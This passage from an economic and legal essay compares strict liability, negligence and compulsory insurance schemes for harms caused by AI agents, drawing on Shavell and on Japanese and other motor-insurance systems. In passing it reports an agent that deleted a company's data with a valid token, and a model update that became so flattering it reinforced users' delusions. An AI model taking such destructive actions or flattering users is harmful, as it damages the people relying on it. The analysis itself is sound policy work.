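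Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that strict liability has a general advantage, which is that somebody who pays for every accident has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including those no court would think of. He doubts that courts could decide whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how thoroughly a manufacturer should test a new material. AI agents raise similar questions. JOLT Digest, published by students of technology law at Harvard, gives the example of a hospital whose doctors use AI to find tumours they have never seen before, where a court would have to decide how much time the doctors should spend verifying each result.

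Courts are even worse at judging whether an activity should have taken place. To decide that the company should not have run the task, a court would have to know that the task was worth 6 euros to the company rather than 8. Shavell assumes that courts do not consider the question.

Findings of fault may also depend on more than how careful each party was. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study by Best and Donohue of American states where victims who bear more than half of the fault recover nothing. Juries there were less likely to put a victim's share above 50 per cent than juries in states where a larger share only reduces the award. If jurors choose the percentages partly for their consequences, a deployer cannot be sure that care will protect it.

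Negligence law could improve, however. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. Courts also need no special expertise to judge many precautions, such as keeping backups separate from live data. Strict liability has a greater advantage when agents fail in ways that no rule yet covers.

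### Deployers who cannot pay

A company with 200,000 euros cannot pay damages of 1 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that such a company will treat the damages as if they were only 200,000 euros. It may then take too little care and do too much of a risky activity, even under strict liability. Shavell's example is a power company with 100 million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

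Insolvency weakens a company's incentive to take care, and it does so more under strict liability than under negligence. Taking due care frees a company from liability completely under negligence, but it saves the company less under strict liability because it only makes an accident less likely.

In the example, a deployer with assets of A euros has an expected loss of A/100,000 euros per task without safeguards. Under negligence, safeguards costing 3 euros remove this loss, so they pay for themselves if A is at least 300,000. Under strict liability, they only reduce it to A/250,000, which saves the deployer 6 euros per million euros of assets, so A must be at least 500,000. The deployer gives up the task only if 3 euros plus A/250,000 exceeds 6 euros, which happens when A is over 750,000.

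| Deployer's assets | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Below €300,000 | Runs the task without safeguards | Runs the task without safeguards |
| €300,000 to €500,000 | Runs it with safeguards | Runs it without safeguards |
| €500,000 to €750,000 | Runs it with safeguards | Runs it with safeguards |
| Above €750,000 | Runs it with safeguards | Does not run it |

For deployers who have between 300,000 and 500,000 euros, strict liability is the more dangerous rule. They run the task under both rules, but the expected loss to outsiders is 10 euros per task under strict liability, compared with 4 under the other rule. Many small businesses that use agents may have less than that.

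Strict liability gives deployers with limited assets even less reason to take precautions that reduce the damage from an accident instead of preventing it. Narrow credentials and separate backups mostly reduce damage. Suppose these safeguards left the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 but cut the loss from 1 million euros to 400,000. A deployer with 400,000 euros would lose everything in an accident either way, so under strict liability it would gain nothing from buying them. If the task were valuable enough to run with or without the safeguards, they would pay for themselves only if the deployer had at least 700,000 euros. Under negligence, the threshold would still be 300,000 euros.

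Economists disagree about how widely Shavell's comparison applies. He assumes that care takes effort rather than money. If it costs money, a company that spends more on care has less left for victims to claim, which makes care cheaper for a company that may go bankrupt. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) finds that in that case strict liability leads to more care than negligence does. In the example, 3 euros is too little to change the thresholds noticeably.

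Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also consider victims who never sue, and find that negligence is not always better. This matters for agents because victims often cannot tell whose agent harmed them. Suppose 60 per cent of victims can identify the deployer, but only 25 per cent of all victims can also prove that it was careless. Under negligence, a deployer with plenty of money expects to pay 2.50 euros per task if it skips the safeguards, so it skips them. Under strict liability, it expects to pay 6 euros without safeguards and 5.40 with them, so it buys them. Strict liability can therefore produce more care when fault is hard to prove, even if many victims never sue.

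A large company could also limit its liability on purpose by running its agents through a subsidiary with 100,000 euros. That subsidiary would face only 1 euro in expected damages for doing the task without safeguards. Kolt similarly fears that if the law held specialised agents to a higher standard, large developers such as OpenAI and Google might stop building them and leave the work to smaller companies with less reliable products.

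Shavell's remedies include making a parent company pay for its subsidiary, regulating safety directly and, for some conduct, criminal penalties. Lawmakers could also require deployers to own a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may exclude people with few assets who should be allowed to take part. If every deployer had to own 1 million euros, the florist could not run the agent for a task worth 50 euros, even though she would be willing to pay the expected loss of 4 euros.

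### Victims who relax and deployers who hide accidents

If somebody else always pays, victims have less reason to protect themselves. The usual answer is to reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was careless, as German law does. In Shavell's model, this rule makes victims careful but does not affect how much they expose themselves to the risk, so pedestrians look before crossing but walk more than they would if they bore their own losses. He proves that no rule based only on the harm and on how careful each side was can fix this, because a fix would require the injurer and the victim each to bear the whole loss.

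A legislature must therefore decide whose activity matters more. The choice is easy in the bakery's case, because it would make no sense for the bakery to have fewer freezers to prevent accidents caused by a neighbour's agent. The choice is harder when a company connects its systems to hundreds of other companies' agents and profits from each connection. Such a company controls much of its own exposure, and strict liability would give it no reason to limit its connections.

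Strict liability also gives careful deployers a reason to keep quiet about accidents. Under negligence, a company that took due care can describe an accident openly, at least in theory, because it owes nothing. Under strict liability, the same company saves 1 million euros if the victim never learns whose agent caused the damage. Silence also harms other deployers, who may be running the same model. Crane published his account of the PocketOS deletion within a day, and anyone with a similar token could learn from it. If he had faced claims from all his customers, his lawyers might have advised him to wait.

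A negligence rule gives careless companies a strong reason to hide what happened, especially logs that show what they failed to do. Under strict liability, the reason for an accident matters less to the claim, so once a victim has identified the company responsible, that company has little to gain by hiding the cause. A company that hasn't been identified still has a reason to hide its involvement. A duty to report serious accidents, with penalties larger than the damages a company would avoid by staying silent, would address this directly. The law similarly punishes drivers who leave the scene of a crash.

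### Agents that replace people

The most serious safety objection is that strict liability applied only to AI agents could lead companies to use people for jobs that agents do more safely. Suppose a task is worth 20 euros to a company, so it will have the task done either way. A clerk charges 5 euros and causes an expected loss of 8 euros to outsiders. An agent with safeguards costs 3 euros and causes an expected loss of 4. If the clerk's accidents are nobody's fault, the company pays nothing for them. Strict liability would make it pay for the agent's accidents, raising the agent's expected cost to 7 euros. The company would therefore choose the clerk, and the expected loss to outsiders would double.

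How often this happens depends on why people cause accidents. If carelessness causes half of the clerk's expected loss, the company already owes 4 euros as the clerk's employer. The clerk then costs 9 euros and the agent 7, so the company chooses the agent. The objection is strongest for jobs in which careful people often cause harm, or in which a worker's carelessness is hard to prove.

German vehicle law avoids the problem because the keeper is strictly liable whether a person or a computer is driving. A transport company that replaces its drivers with safer software pays for fewer accidents. A law that copied the keeper's liability but applied it only to software would lose this advantage. Legislators could instead make businesses strictly liable for certain activities, such as controlling electrical equipment that can damage a neighbour's equipment, whether a person or software carries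 them out. That would be a much larger change to the law than a rule for AI agents.

Strict liability is working as intended if it slows adoption only because some tasks are worth less than the harm agents cause by doing them. Moving liability to developers would not always speed up adoption. De Chiara and colleagues find that users sometimes adopt AI partly to shift the blame to a liable developer. In other cases they avoid it because they expect to check its work less and fear for their reputation if it fails.

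### When two agents collide

Shavell's 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles contains a result that seems to undermine strict liability. If two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses 25,000 dollars, each must pay the other 25,000 dollars under strict liability. The payments cancel out, so both owners end up where they would have been with no liability at all.

Each owner therefore ignores half of the harm. In Shavell's example, an owner could spend $1,000 more on a safer car and prevent an expected 0.025 accidents. This would save the two owners a total of $1,250, but the buyer would save only $625, so the buyer keeps the less safe car. For the same reason, owners travel too much. Making manufacturers strictly liable changes nothing, because they pass the cost on to their customers, who receive compensation for their own losses.

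Shavell proposes that each side pay its damages to the state instead of to the other side. Each owner would then bear the full 50,000-dollar cost of the accident and would choose the right amount of safety and travel. Accident victims would rely on their own insurance. Guerra and colleagues object that people who receive no damages have no reason to sue. Shavell accepts that both sides would want to conceal the accident, but expects the vehicles' electronic records to reveal it.

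The result applies to agents when both sides run one and both suffer losses, as when two companies' purchasing agents send each other's systems into a loop of false orders. It does not apply to the bakery, which has no agent and causes the florist no loss. Where one side causes the harm and the other suffers it, Shavell thinks ordinary strict liability, with a defence for the victim's carelessness, may work tolerably well. As more businesses run agents, more accidents will resemble the collision. Payments to the state would then be hard to enforce, because the authorities have no record of agents' actions comparable to the one Shavell expects for cars.

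## Compulsory insurance and the pooling of losses

Strict liability does not compensate an injured pedestrian if the vehicle's operator cannot pay. She did not choose who hit her and could not check beforehand whether they had the money. Countries that make vehicle operators liable without fault therefore also make them buy insurance. Operators with few assets also have less reason to be careful, but the stated purpose of Japan's Act is to protect the injured. Japan's system is worth examining in detail because compulsory insurance for AI agents would face many of the same problems.

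### How Japan gets vehicles insured

Article 5 of the 1955 Act (English text from Japanese Law Translation) forbids operating a vehicle without liability insurance. The penalty is up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. Article 12 requires a separate contract for each vehicle.

Few owners can break this rule unnoticed. Under Article 9, the authorities must refuse to register a vehicle or renew its inspection certificate unless the owner proves the vehicle is insured until the certificate expires. Mopeds and small motorcycles, which need no inspection, must display a sticker showing when their insurance ends.

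The owner and the insurer also can't cancel the contract just by agreeing to. If the insurer rescinds it because the owner gave false information, the rescission takes effect only after seven days. The insurer must pay for any accident before then, and can then reclaim the money from the owner.

Under Article 16, victims can claim directly from the insurer, which helps if the operator is bankrupt or won't cooperate. They can also ask for part of the money before liability is settled. Apart from a rule for vehicles with two policies, Article 14 releases the insurer only if the policyholder or the insured person acted in bad faith, for instance by deliberately running someone over. Even then, the victim can claim from the insurer, and the government reimburses the insurer and pursues the culprit.

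Japan's compulsory automobile insurance has modest limits. Japanese Law Translation's *Order for Enforcement of the Act on Securing Compensation for Automobile Accidents* (1955) sets the limit for a death at 30 million yen, plus 1.2 million for injuries that led to it. According to MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, the limit is 40 million yen for the most severe disabilities and 1.2 million for injuries that heal. These limits apply to each victim separately, and the operator owes any damages above them.

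### Premiums without profit

An insurer may refuse a customer only for a reason the government has recognised. Article 25 requires premiums to be as low as possible while covering the costs of an efficient business, which officials call the "no-loss, no-profit" principle. All insurers charge the same premiums for compulsory automobile liability insurance (CALI), according to MLIT's *Financial Resources for the CALI System*. The price of two years' cover for a private car fell from 41,850 yen in the late 1980s to 17,650 yen in 2023, mainly because cars had become safer and accidents rarer.

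Jiji Press' *Japan to Raise Auto Liability Insurance Premiums* (2026) reports an average premium increase of 6.2 per cent from 1 November 2026. The increase, the first in 13 years, brings the private car premium to 18,560 yen.

People in Japan drove less during the pandemic, which left the compulsory motor insurance scheme with a surplus of 723.9 billion yen. In 2023 the government's advisory council decided to return it to motorists over five years by deliberately setting premiums too low to cover payouts. For contracts starting in 2025, the Financial Services Agency (2026) put net premiums at 435.2 billion yen and payouts at 560.1 billion. The agency explains that some of the surplus remained, but the fall in accidents was levelling off and medical costs per accident were rising. Waiting until fiscal 2027 to raise premiums would have meant an increase of 7 to 12 per cent.

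The insurers also share the risk among themselves. Under Article 28-4 they pool their premiums, after deducting costs and a government levy, and divide both the pool and the payouts by the same fixed percentages. Suppose an insurer with a 10 per cent share covers a coach that crashes and kills thirty people. The deaths cost 900 million yen at the basic limit, of which that insurer bears 90 million. Pooling makes the duty to accept every customer tolerable, since no insurer bears alone the losses caused by bad drivers it could not turn away.

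### Victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers

When a driver flees or has no insurance, the government pays the victim under Articles 71 and 72, within legal limits and after deducting what they receive from health insurance or workers' compensation. It then takes over the victim's claim against the driver.

Motorists finance the programme through a levy in their premiums, and the levy for a private car is only 4 yen a year. The programme spent 629 million yen in fiscal 2023, according to the accounts of Japan's transport ministry, roughly a thousandth of what insurers pay out in a year. It can be this small because nearly every vehicle is insured and carries a number plate.

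Germany also requires keepers to insure, lets victims claim directly from the insurer, and has an insurer-run guarantee fund for victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. But German compulsory insurance covers property damage as well as injuries, and insurers set their own prices.

### Why pooling works for cars

An insurer can promise to pay for thousands of unpredictable accidents because their total cost is predictable. Predicting it requires many policyholders, individual losses that are small compared with the pool, and accidents that are mostly independent, so that a crash in Osaka does not make one in Sapporo more likely.

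Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a loss of 100,000 euros. On average, 100 of them cause a loss each year, which costs the insurer 10 million euros, or 1,000 euros per deployer. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed 130 in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer with 3 million euros in reserve on top of the premiums is fairly safe.

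Now suppose all 10,000 agents run on the same model, and the only danger is a fault in that model. On average, the fault occurs in one year out of 100, and in that year every agent causes a loss and the insurer owes 1 billion euros. The average cost is still 10 million a year, but premiums that cover only the average would take 100 years to add up to 1 billion, and the fault could occur well before then.

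The insurer therefore needs far more capital. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting their money at risk, each deployer's premium has to cover that as well as the average loss. The middle row of the table assumes that the deployers are split equally among three models whose faults are independent.

| What the 10,000 deployers share | Average claims per year | Claims in a bad year | Extra capital needed | Yearly cost of that capital per deployer |
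|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €10 million | €13 million | €3 million | €15 |
| One of three models | €10 million | €333 million | €323 million | about €1,600 |
| A single model | €10 million | €1 billion | €990 million | about €5,000 |

Selling more policies helps only in the top row. With 40,000 independent deployers, total losses would vary half as much relative to premiums, but if all 40,000 used a single model, the bad year would cost 4 billion euros. A pool like Japan's wouldn't solve this either, because it protects an insurer whose losses are worse than the others', and here all the insurers would have heavy losses in the same week.

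### How far agents share their risks

The real market is closest to the middle row. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80 per cent of deployments. A flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every product built on it. In 2025 OpenAI updated a model to make it more agreeable and found that it had become so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions. The company withdrew the update a week later.

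Agents have other risks in common besides their models. Three cloud companies provide about 60 per cent of the computing services that agents run on, many agents use the same protocol to connect to other software, and some attacks work on models from several developers. A court ruling can also make thousands of deployers liable at once. The three models in the table may therefore be less independent than assumed.

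However, the table assumes that a fault makes every agent cause a loss, which is unlikely. The PocketOS deletion, for example, also depended on a powerful token and badly placed backups. Every copy of a model might tend to guess at destructive commands but do harm only where the deployer's safeguards were weak. Developers can also correct a fault quickly once they notice it.

Much of the worry about concentration is also about outages. If a model stops working, thousands of businesses may lose a day's revenue, but their agents mostly do nothing and so rarely harm outsiders. An insurer that covers only the deployer's liability to others would not pay for most of that loss. Its main risk is a model that keeps working but does the wrong thing. Trout and colleagues note that no failure shared across agents has yet caused a major loss, so nobody can say how much of the risk is shared. Even a small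 shared portion matters. If nine tenths of each deployer's risk were independent and one tenth came from a fault in a single model, the bad year would come once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, but it would still cost about 1 billion euros.

(Cars will lose some of their advantage as well, once large fleets run the same driving software.)

### What insurers covered in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90 per cent of the insurance industry's exposure to agents came from policies that did not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. An ordinary liability policy covers property damage that a business causes, so the florist's policy might well pay for the freezer, although her insurer never priced the risk.

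American insurers have begun to remove AI coverage from general liability policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms most of them use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model would probably count even if it only switched coolers on and off. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer cited in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use these forms. By the time of the July blueprint, regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the AI exclusions insurers had filed.

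Cyber insurers have been more willing to cover AI agents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are mostly clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions. But most of these policies pay only after a security event such as a break-in, and an agent can do damage with access that somebody deliberately gave it. PocketOS's agent used a valid token. Some insurance executives also said that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for losses that one model causes at many organisations.

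A few insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell policies designed for AI that cover risks such as false outputs and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at 50 million dollars, which is far too little for the largest companies but far more than the florist would need to replace damaged freezers. She is more likely to have trouble with what her insurance covers. Her general policy may exclude damage by AI, and a policy written for false statements and leaked data may not cover a neighbour's burnt-out equipment.

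Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that arise from a failure of the underlying model. This makes sense for the insurer, because it removes the losses in the bottom rows of the table. Under strict liability, however, it would leave a large gap in the florist's cover, because she would still owe the bakery for the model's mistakes. She and the insurer would also argue about the cause, since without proper logs they often could not tell a model's failure from a customer's bad settings. Under a rule like Article 14, the insurer would have to pay the bakery anyway, which would protect the bakery but leave the insurer with the risk it was trying to avoid.

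### A mutual for developers and a state backstop

Under the blueprint, the leading AI developers would set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover the largest losses. The developers would insure and inspect one another and pay for safety research together. The proposal is modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the American nuclear power industry's mutual, which charges safe operators lower premiums.

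The comparison has two weaknesses. The nuclear mutual began as a way for operators to insure against their own losses, whereas a mutual for AI would also have to pay outsiders. The nuclear mutual can also spread its losses over dozens of power stations, while an AI mutual would have perhaps half a dozen developers to share them, and a technique that breaks one developer's model may break the others.

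The mutual could pass part of its risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues expect the bonds to contribute little because they make up only about 0.5 per cent of cover for cyber risks.

The state would pay for what remains. In the United States, under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first 500 million dollars of the cost of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about 13 billion more, and the government pays the rest. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but would offer virtually no cover for those above 50 billion. They want governments to ask for something in return for their support, such as security requirements or a premium. The American terrorism insurance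 programme is a warning, because it is a plain subsidy and there is evidence that it has made the people it protects less careful.

Several people who wrote the blueprint would profit from a larger market. Some work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the brokers Aon and Tysers. Four, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also maintains one of the safety standards that the blueprint compares. Others work for Anthropic and OpenAI, and a state backstop could relieve those companies of part of their liability. Not every author endorses every claim. These interests give good reason to doubt the prediction that companies could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030. They give less reason to doubt the account of shared risks, because that account makes insurance harder to sell.

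### A registration check for agents

Compulsory insurance for agents would need a check that stops deployers who have no insurance, similar to Japan's vehicle inspection. The model's developer is the obvious candidate to run it. The developer could require proof of insurance before giving a customer access and end that access when the policy ends, much as a Japanese inspection certificate cannot outlast the vehicle's insurance. Three companies supply most of the market, which would make the check easy to carry out, although the same concentration makes losses hard to insure.

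An insurance check by the developer would miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines. It would also catch too many others, because the developer cannot easily tell whether a customer is drafting letters or running coolers. If the law exempted software that cannot change anything, the exemption would be best applied by the companies that grant the power to make changes, such as a bank that accepts payment orders or a cloud provider that issues access tokens. But there are thousands of these companies, and they may not know who will use a token, as Railway did not in the PocketOS case. A check by the developer, with a simple declaration for customers who only want text, would probably miss less.

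Japan's rule of one contract per vehicle would not work for AI agents, because an agent such as CreatorBot can start several others for an afternoon and then shut them down. A single policy should cover all the agents a deployer runs. Insurers should charge for it by usage, as Trout and colleagues already recommend.

The limits would need changing too. Japan can set a limit for each victim and none for the accident as a whole, because even a bad crash injures a limited number of people. One faulty update could harm thousands, so insurers would want a limit on the total. They would then have to define a single event, which can be difficult. After the attacks on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the attacks counted as one event or two. A statute could settle this in advance by treating all losses from the same fault in the same version of a model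 as one event.

### Whether a mandate can come before the market

Japan forbids insurers to turn motorists away. A legislature could impose the same duty for AI agents, but an insurer that cannot price a risk and fears being bankrupted by it can stop selling that kind of insurance altogether. The insurance requirement would then work as a ban for the florist, who would have to switch off her agent, while a large company might be allowed to set aside its own money instead.

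Insurers could also withdraw cover suddenly, after years in which the mandate had worked well. When they withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans. Flights and large construction projects stopped until the government intervened. If the law required insurance for every agent, one disaster could stop agents that had nothing to do with it.

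Waiting for the market has a drawback too. Insurers learn from claims, and they get few while most of the risk is hidden in old policies or excluded from new ones. They may never have the kind of record they have for cars, because agents change so quickly. The length of the tasks agents can complete was doubling about every four months when Trout and colleagues wrote, so last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's. But a long record isn't always necessary. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers were rating the risk of nuclear accidents accurately by the 1970s with very little data, and attribute this partly to engineers who inspected the plants.

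A legislature that did not want to wait could cap what insurers must cover. Suppose that, for the 10,000 deployers who share a single model, insurers pay the first 50 million euros after a fault and the state pays the other 950 million. Insurers would need about 300 euros a year from each deployer, 50 for the average loss and 250 for the cost of holding capital. The state would have to charge each deployer 950 euros a year to break even on average. Each deployer would therefore pay 1,250 euros a year, compared with about 6,000 if private insurers carried the whole risk. The state can charge less because it can borrow after the disaster and doesn't have to keep a billion euros ready. But if the true chance of a fault is 3 per cent a year instead of 1, taxpayers would lose 19 million euros a year on average, and they would probably find out only after several faults.

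With such a backstop, a mandate could reasonably begin with agents that control buildings and machinery. Insurers already know what a freezer costs, and the damage depends partly on local conditions such as the wiring, so fewer losses would occur at the same time. Agents that handle data could follow once insurers had some experience with them.

A fund like the one the Expert Group proposed for victims of unidentified technology could start even earlier, since it does not depend on insurers' willingness to sell cover. A small levy on model usage fees could finance it. But the fund would probably not stay as cheap as Japan's programme, because agents carry nothing like a number plate to identify their deployers. If victims could not identify the deployer in a quarter of cases, the fund would have to pay a third as much as all the insurers together.

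## How insurance changes the care people take

Strict liability gives deployers a reason to be careful because accidents cost them money. Insurance covers that cost, so it can remove the reason. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for people's tendency to take less care, or do more of a risky activity, once an insurer bears the loss. It arises when policyholders can affect the risk but their premiums do not depend on what they do, usually because the insurer cannot observe their behavior.

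Moral hazard and adverse selection look similar in the data because, in both cases, well-insured companies have more accidents. A company that stops checking its agents' access tokens after buying a policy shows moral hazard, while one that buys a large policy because it already knows its tokens are badly managed shows adverse selection. *Effects of Insurance Incentives on Road Safety* (Dionne and Liu, 2017) explains that the cause matters because basing prices on past conduct may reduce accidents if the problem is moral hazard, while sorting customers by risk works better against adverse selection. Compulsory insurance stops the safest deployers from dropping out, but it also extends moral hazard to deployers who would otherwise have gone without cover.

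### Premiums that reward safeguards

In the earlier example, safeguards costing 3 euros per task cut the expected harm from 10 euros to 4, so an uninsured company with enough money to pay damages buys them.

Suppose an insurer covers the whole loss for a flat 4 euros, trusting the company to use the safeguards. If the company drops them, it saves 3 euros and the insurer loses 6. The insurer therefore has to charge 10 euros, and the company still has no reason to buy the safeguards, since they would raise its cost to 13. If the insurer cuts the premium to 4 euros when the safeguards are in place, the company buys them again. Any discount over 3 euros is enough, so the insurer can underestimate the safeguards' 6-euro benefit by almost half.

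An insurer that cannot see the safeguards can use a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Contract | Company's cost per task without safeguards | With safeguards | Buys them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | €10.00 | €7.00 | Yes |
| Flat premium of €10 | €10.00 | €13.00 | No |
| Premium of €10, or €4 with safeguards | €10.00 | €7.00 | Yes |
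| Flat premium of €8, deductible of €200,000 | €10.00 | €11.80 | No |
| Flat premium of €1.60, deductible of €600,000 | €7.60 | €7.00 | Yes |

The deductible has to exceed 500,000 euros before the safeguards pay for themselves. A florist could not pay that much, so deductibles work best for the companies that need insurance least. A cap on cover has the same weakness. If the insurer pays only the first 400,000 euros of a 1 million euro loss, a rich company has a good reason to prevent the loss, because it would have to pay the other 600,000. A poor company would go bankrupt, and the victim would lose whatever it could not pay.

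### What happened when American motorists had to insure

The best-known evidence that insurance makes motorists less careful comes from the United States, where most states made it compulsory after 1970. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) examined all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Because states with many uninsured drivers also differ from others in many other ways, the study used only the changes in insurance that the new laws caused. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9 per cent. Each one-point reduction led to about 2 per cent more traffic deaths.

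That effect is surprisingly large. If the newly insured had been average drivers, 1 per cent of drivers would have had to become three times as dangerous to add 2 per cent to deaths. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who avoid insurance may be riskier drivers to begin with. But when they measured the effect of the laws on deaths directly, they sometimes found an increase and sometimes a decrease. Their explanation is that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. The mixed results could also mean that the 2 per cent figure is unreliable. But *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, also reports that death rates tended to be higher when states raised the minimum amount of cover.

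Some states also adopted no-fault insurance, which despite its name is almost the opposite of strict liability. Injured drivers claim from their own insurer and usually cannot sue the other driver over a minor injury, so careless drivers don't pay for all the harm they cause. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that these limits on lawsuits increased traffic deaths by about 6 per cent, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year if applied to the whole country. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they looked only at the years around each change in the law.

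Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, also find higher death rates under no-fault, using data from 1968 to 1994. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a version of the study that begins in 1982 and puts the difference at 5.5 to 9.9 per cent. Before adjustment, no-fault states had about 15 per cent fewer fatal accidents for the distance driven. The increase appears only after adjusting for differences such as speeding, alcohol and rural roads, and for the possibility that states adopted no-fault because they had many accidents. Earlier studies disagreed, and one found that no-fault reduced deaths.

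This research compares insured drivers with uninsured ones, and drivers who can be sued for carelessness with drivers who often cannot. It doesn't compare strict liability with negligence, but it does support the more general idea that people take less care when accidents cost them less. Drivers also have their own lives to protect, whereas a deployer whose agent ruins a stranger's freezer is in no physical danger. Insurance might therefore reduce a deployer's care more than a driver's.

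### Prices based on drivers' records

Insurers can restore some of the incentive to take care through experience rating, which means basing premiums on the policyholder's record. In France, an at-fault accident raises a driver's premium by 25 per cent, and a year without one lowers it by 5 per cent. Every insurer must apply the same adjustment, so drivers cannot escape it by switching.

*Adverse selection and moral hazard in insurance* describes a test based on this rule. After one accident, another would cost the driver more, so drivers who respond to prices should have fewer accidents than before. Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour (2010), in *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance*, extended the test and applied it to French data from 1995 to 1997. Earlier French research had found little moral hazard, but they found it among drivers with less than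 15 years' experience, though not among the others. The discount may be part of the explanation, because it takes about 14 years without an accident to earn the largest one, and a driver who has it keeps it after a first accident.

The premium for Japan's compulsory motor insurance doesn't depend on the driver's record, but the voluntary cover that most motorists buy on top rewards years without a claim. This reward can encourage careful driving, which reduces the risk of claims under both policies. Motorists with only the compulsory policy get no such reward.

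In Quebec, a public insurer covers injuries regardless of fault. Until 1992 it charged every driver the same. It then began to charge more to drivers with demerit points for traffic violations, and according to Carscoops it still does in 2026. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) estimates, from a sample of about 40,000 drivers, that the change reduced violations by 15 per cent. The study had no comparison group, because everyone in the province has the same insurer. Police officers may also have written fewer tickets once each ticket cost the driver more. However, *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l'assurance automobile* (Dionne and Vanasse, 1997) found that the new prices also reduced accidents, which more lenient ticketing would not explain.

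Shenzhen, China, provides a better comparison. In March 2011 the city strengthened the link between premiums and past claims, and in October it added surcharges for traffic violations, such as 30 per cent for drunk driving. Nearby Foshan kept its old prices. Dionne and Liu followed about 64,000 vehicles in the two cities and found that the surcharges for violations reduced claims by 15.1 per cent. The stronger link to past claims had no significant effect, perhaps because it changed little for most drivers. The data cover only voluntary policies from one insurer, held by customers who stayed for at least three years.

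Violations have an advantage over accidents as a basis for insurance prices because they are more common. Drivers in the Quebec sample averaged about one recorded violation every six years and one police-reported accident every fifteen. An insurer that bases prices on violations can therefore respond to dangerous driving before anyone is hurt.

Some insurers now monitor driving directly. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American insurer that offers drivers a chance of a discount if they agree to short-term tracking. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and the volunteers became another 30 per cent safer while the insurer tracked them. But many drivers were reluctant to join, and the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade them.

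### The same tools for agents

Accident records are of little use for pricing small deployers' insurance. A florist who ran the task in the example once a day would almost certainly have a clean record with or without safeguards. A company that runs the task a million times a year would have about ten accidents without safeguards and four with them, a difference an insurer would notice. But even a large company's record goes out of date when the developer updates the model.

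A deployer that issues access tokens with broad permissions or keeps its backups next to its live data will probably keep doing so after its agent is updated. Insurers could charge more for these habits directly, as Shenzhen does for traffic violations. They could also charge more for near misses, such as destructive commands that a safeguard blocked, but that would give deployers a reason to stop recording them.

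Insurers would need to share their records. Before Shenzhen's reform, Chinese insurers already had a price scale based on past claims, but they did not have to share claims records, so drivers with bad records could avoid higher prices by switching insurers. Deployers of AI agents could do the same. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents.

Inspection does not depend on past accidents. Trout and colleagues want insurers to consider audits against safety standards, and perhaps to make some standards a condition of cover. Their main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled malpractice claims to improve medical practice, helping to reduce deaths sharply and make insurance easier to get. These cases are good evidence that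 insurers can improve safety, but neither involved a product that its maker could change overnight. A certificate for an agent might be out of date within weeks. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents regularly and using the scores in place of an accident history.

An insurer can also exclude losses that happen because the policyholder broke a condition, such as keeping backups separate. If insurance is compulsory, the insurer should still pay the victim first and then recover the money from the policyholder, as in Britain. The threat of having to repay the insurer may worry a large company, but it means little to a florist who would go bankrupt anyway.

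Insurance conditions should cover things the deployer controls. Britain's condition about installing critical updates would not suit a hosted agent, because the supplier installs them. A better condition would require the deployer to test each new version before letting it use powerful credentials.

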